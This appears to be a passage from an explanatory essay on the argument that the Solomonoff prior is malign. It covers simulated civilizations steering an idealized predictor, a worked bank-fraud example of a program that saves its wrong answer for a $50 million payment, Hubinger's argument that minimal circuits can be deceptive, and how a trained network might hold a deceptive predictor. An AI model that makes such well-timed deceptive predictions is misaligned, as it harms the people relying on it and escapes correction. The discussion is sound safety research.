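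He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai in which the other world has the same laws as ours and differs only in its starting conditions. Both hypotheses then need equally long descriptions of the laws. One adds our starting conditions and a pointer to our planet, while the other adds different starting conditions and a pointer to a simulation of our planet. The civilization and its technology need no further description, because they develop from the starting conditions. Dai adds that the civilization might run a trillion such simulations, but Wyeth denies that this would multiply its weight by a trillion.

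Wyeth sees the question as roughly whether the other world's physics takes more bits to specify than the pointer to our planet, and he doesn't know the answer. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks it makes demanding assumptions about the other world. Intelligence has to evolve there instead of being written into the program, probably fairly early, because very late times may take too many bits to specify. The inhabitants need enormous computing power. They must also care a great deal about worlds they will never visit, and Wyeth suspects that caring about them this much is a philosophical mistake.

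### Could the inhabitants do it, and would they want to?

The critic who made the estimates above also objected that the inhabitants can't see what their world prints. For every program that prints a 1 for a live cell, an equally short one prints a 0 instead, so the inhabitants can't know which bit they are sending.

Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't need to know whether a program swaps their symbols. Suppose the predictor has seen 0110 and they want it to expect a 1. They write 01101. A program that swaps the two symbols prints 10010, which is wrong from the first bit, so it has no weight left when the predictor reaches the fifth. The remaining programs all predict a 1. The inhabitants still have to guess which place the program reads, and that is the largest item in the table.

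Many simple rules for reading data from a world start at its beginning, long before anyone lives there. Xu replies that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so a late starting time can have one too, and that a direct program also has to specify when the camera starts recording.

The inhabitants might have little motive to simulate other worlds, since they could use the resources for themselves. But even a 1% chance that they try would lower their weight by only 7 bits. Another objection is that civilizations with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu, however, thinks one very simple world might have most of the weight on any given machine, or a hundred equal rivals might each act with a probability of 1%.

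A more awkward problem is that the argument could fail if everyone believed it. Nobody would then trust Solomonoff induction with important decisions, so nobody would gain anything by manipulating it. Xu accepts this, except for worlds whose inhabitants don't notice the danger or can't agree to avoid the method.

### What more data would do

With enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Another reviewer of Xu's post concludes that agents that keep making false predictions eventually lose their influence, so enough data would remove the problem. Nobody can calculate how much data that would take.

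That guarantee also assumes that a program can compute the world, which is generally false if the world reacts to the predictor's answers, because the predictor is uncomputable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can come true because it causes customers to withdraw their money. The reviewer therefore attributes the danger to certain uses of Solomonoff induction, such as those with this kind of feedback. A commenter replied that agents could also wait for important decisions where nobody ever learns the right answer.

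Wyeth expects the danger to fade with time, because moments with short descriptions become rarer, and each one that passes without interference is evidence against the agents. But it would fade very slowly, for the same reason that more data helped Cohen and colleagues' imitator so little. Dai doubts it would fade at all, because the simulators could start again from an untouched copy after each intervention. Some simulations would then always match our history so far.

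### What limits on time and length change

A limit on running time rules out most of this scenario. No program can, in a million steps, simulate a world long enough for life to evolve, let alone for its inhabitants to simulate other worlds. A speed prior has a similar effect without a fixed limit. If each doubling of running time adds a one-bit penalty, a simulation of 2^200 steps is penalized by 200 bits, more than Xu allows for the whole world. He notes that a world with unusually fast agents could still get substantial weight.

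The limit also rules out the direct hypothesis, because simulating our own universe takes far too long. The remaining programs that predict well use shortcuts, and commenters on Wyeth's post discussed whether one of those programs could have an aim. One commenter defended a scheme like Bushnaq's, saying it "still seems to behave sanely" because the error bound carries over.

Another commenter feared that the search would find a program that is itself a general learner, with its own prior and possibly its own goals. The defender thought that a general learner running some rule would almost never be shorter than the rule alone. The critic answered that a moderately complicated world can easily take more bits to describe than a learner does. In Bushnaq's scheme, programs can't read earlier labels, so a learner inside one would have only the current input to learn from. That restriction hardly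 matters if each input includes a long history, as a language model's does.

The two commenters agreed on the mathematics of the error bound. The bound limits only total error, so a program with an aim can stay well within it and save its wrong answers for the predictions where they best serve that aim. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound would rule such programs out.

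Suppose a bank uses the bounded predictor to classify 10,000 payments as genuine or fraudulent. All of them are for $100 except one, which is for $50 million and is fraudulent. A correct rule takes 200 bits and is always right. Another program takes 190 bits, gives the same answers on the small payments, and assigns probability 1 to the large one being genuine. Its starting weight is 1,024 times that of the correct rule, and the small payments never change that ratio because the two programs agree on them. On the large payment, the mixture gives the correct answer a probability of 1/1,025, so its log loss is about 10 bits.

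The predictor's loss is within the 200 bits that the bound allows. It was right 99.99% of the time and lost an average of 0.001 bits per payment. Once the bank learns the truth, the dishonest program loses all its weight, but the money is already gone. The same error on a small payment would also have lost the predictor 10 bits, but it would have cost at most $100. If a flawed rule with no aim made its single error at random, the chance of that error falling on the large payment would be only one in 10,000.

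The example assumes that the dishonest program is shorter. If it took 210 bits, the mixture would give the correct answer a probability of 1,024/1,025 and the bank would be safe. So the bound doesn't protect against well-timed errors, but a program that makes them still has to start with more weight than the honest one. In the unbounded scheme, that advantage was supposed to come from a simulated world that explained the data in few bits. Under a tight time limit, it would have to come from somewhere else, such as the kind of bit count that the argument for scheming relies on.

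### The smallest circuit for a task

In 2018, Christiano asked whether limiting size and running time together would be enough to exclude agents. Circuit size reflects both, since every step of a calculation adds gates, so the smallest circuit for a task has little room for irrelevant computation. If that circuit could never contain an optimizer with its own aim, searching for small circuits would be a safe way to find predictors.

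Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that agents could lead the ideal predictor astray. According to Xu's summary, this is because a fast program may run other programs that are less efficient. For example, a fast way to solve a classification problem might be to search for a neural network that fits, then use it. Restricting the search to efficient networks could add more time than an efficient network would save.

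Suppose a circuit receives some examples of a task and has to classify a new case. It could search for any network that fits the examples, which takes a million gates, and then run the network it finds, which takes 20,000 more, for a total of 1.02 million. A stricter search would find a network that needs only 10,000 gates, but the search itself takes 1.5 million, for a total of 1.51 million. The smaller circuit is therefore the one that runs the larger network. The size limit doesn't control what that network's extra 10,000 gates do, and they might serve an aim unrelated to the task.

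This undermines the hope that a small circuit is automatically free of unwanted aims, but it doesn't make such aims likely, since the spare gates could just as well do nothing of interest. How likely such aims are depends on which networks a quick search tends to find, and the size of the circuit doesn't determine that.

### From the ideal to a trained network

A network could at most reason about the simulations in Christiano's original argument, not run them, but one reviewer of Xu's post thinks reasoning about them would be enough. On this view, the problem threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that favors simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations, including neural networks and systems with speed priors. Such a system might conclude that simulators are the best explanation for why it is the one making an important decision, then act to please them.

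One commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, and suggested that an AI could stop and ask a person whenever its motives conflicted. A system that consults people when its hypotheses disagree, like the imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose, can detect the disagreement only if it gives the honest hypothesis enough weight. If the simulators' hypothesis is 30 bits ahead, the honest one has less than a billionth of the weight.

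In a more ordinary version of the problem, the network itself contains something like the dishonest program at the bank. This would require four things. The network's design and training data would have to make a predictor with its own aim easier to represent than one without. Gradient training would have to be able to find that predictor, and it can't find even some very short rules. The predictor would have to recognize which predictions matter. And its dishonest predictions would have to take effect before anyone could correct it, which is often possible when a network is deployed with its weights frozen.

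Christiano does think the choice of prior matters for real systems. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, he argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse, and he considers this an alignment problem. According to Xu, Christiano applies roughly the same argument to networks as to Solomonoff's prior and expects catastrophic generalization. Xu says the result for Solomonoff's prior may not be relevant in the real world, because the prior is so hard to compute. In a 2022 post listed in the index *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner accepts in the title that the prior is malign and adds, "It's not a big deal." Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he isn't sure the question bears on alignment.
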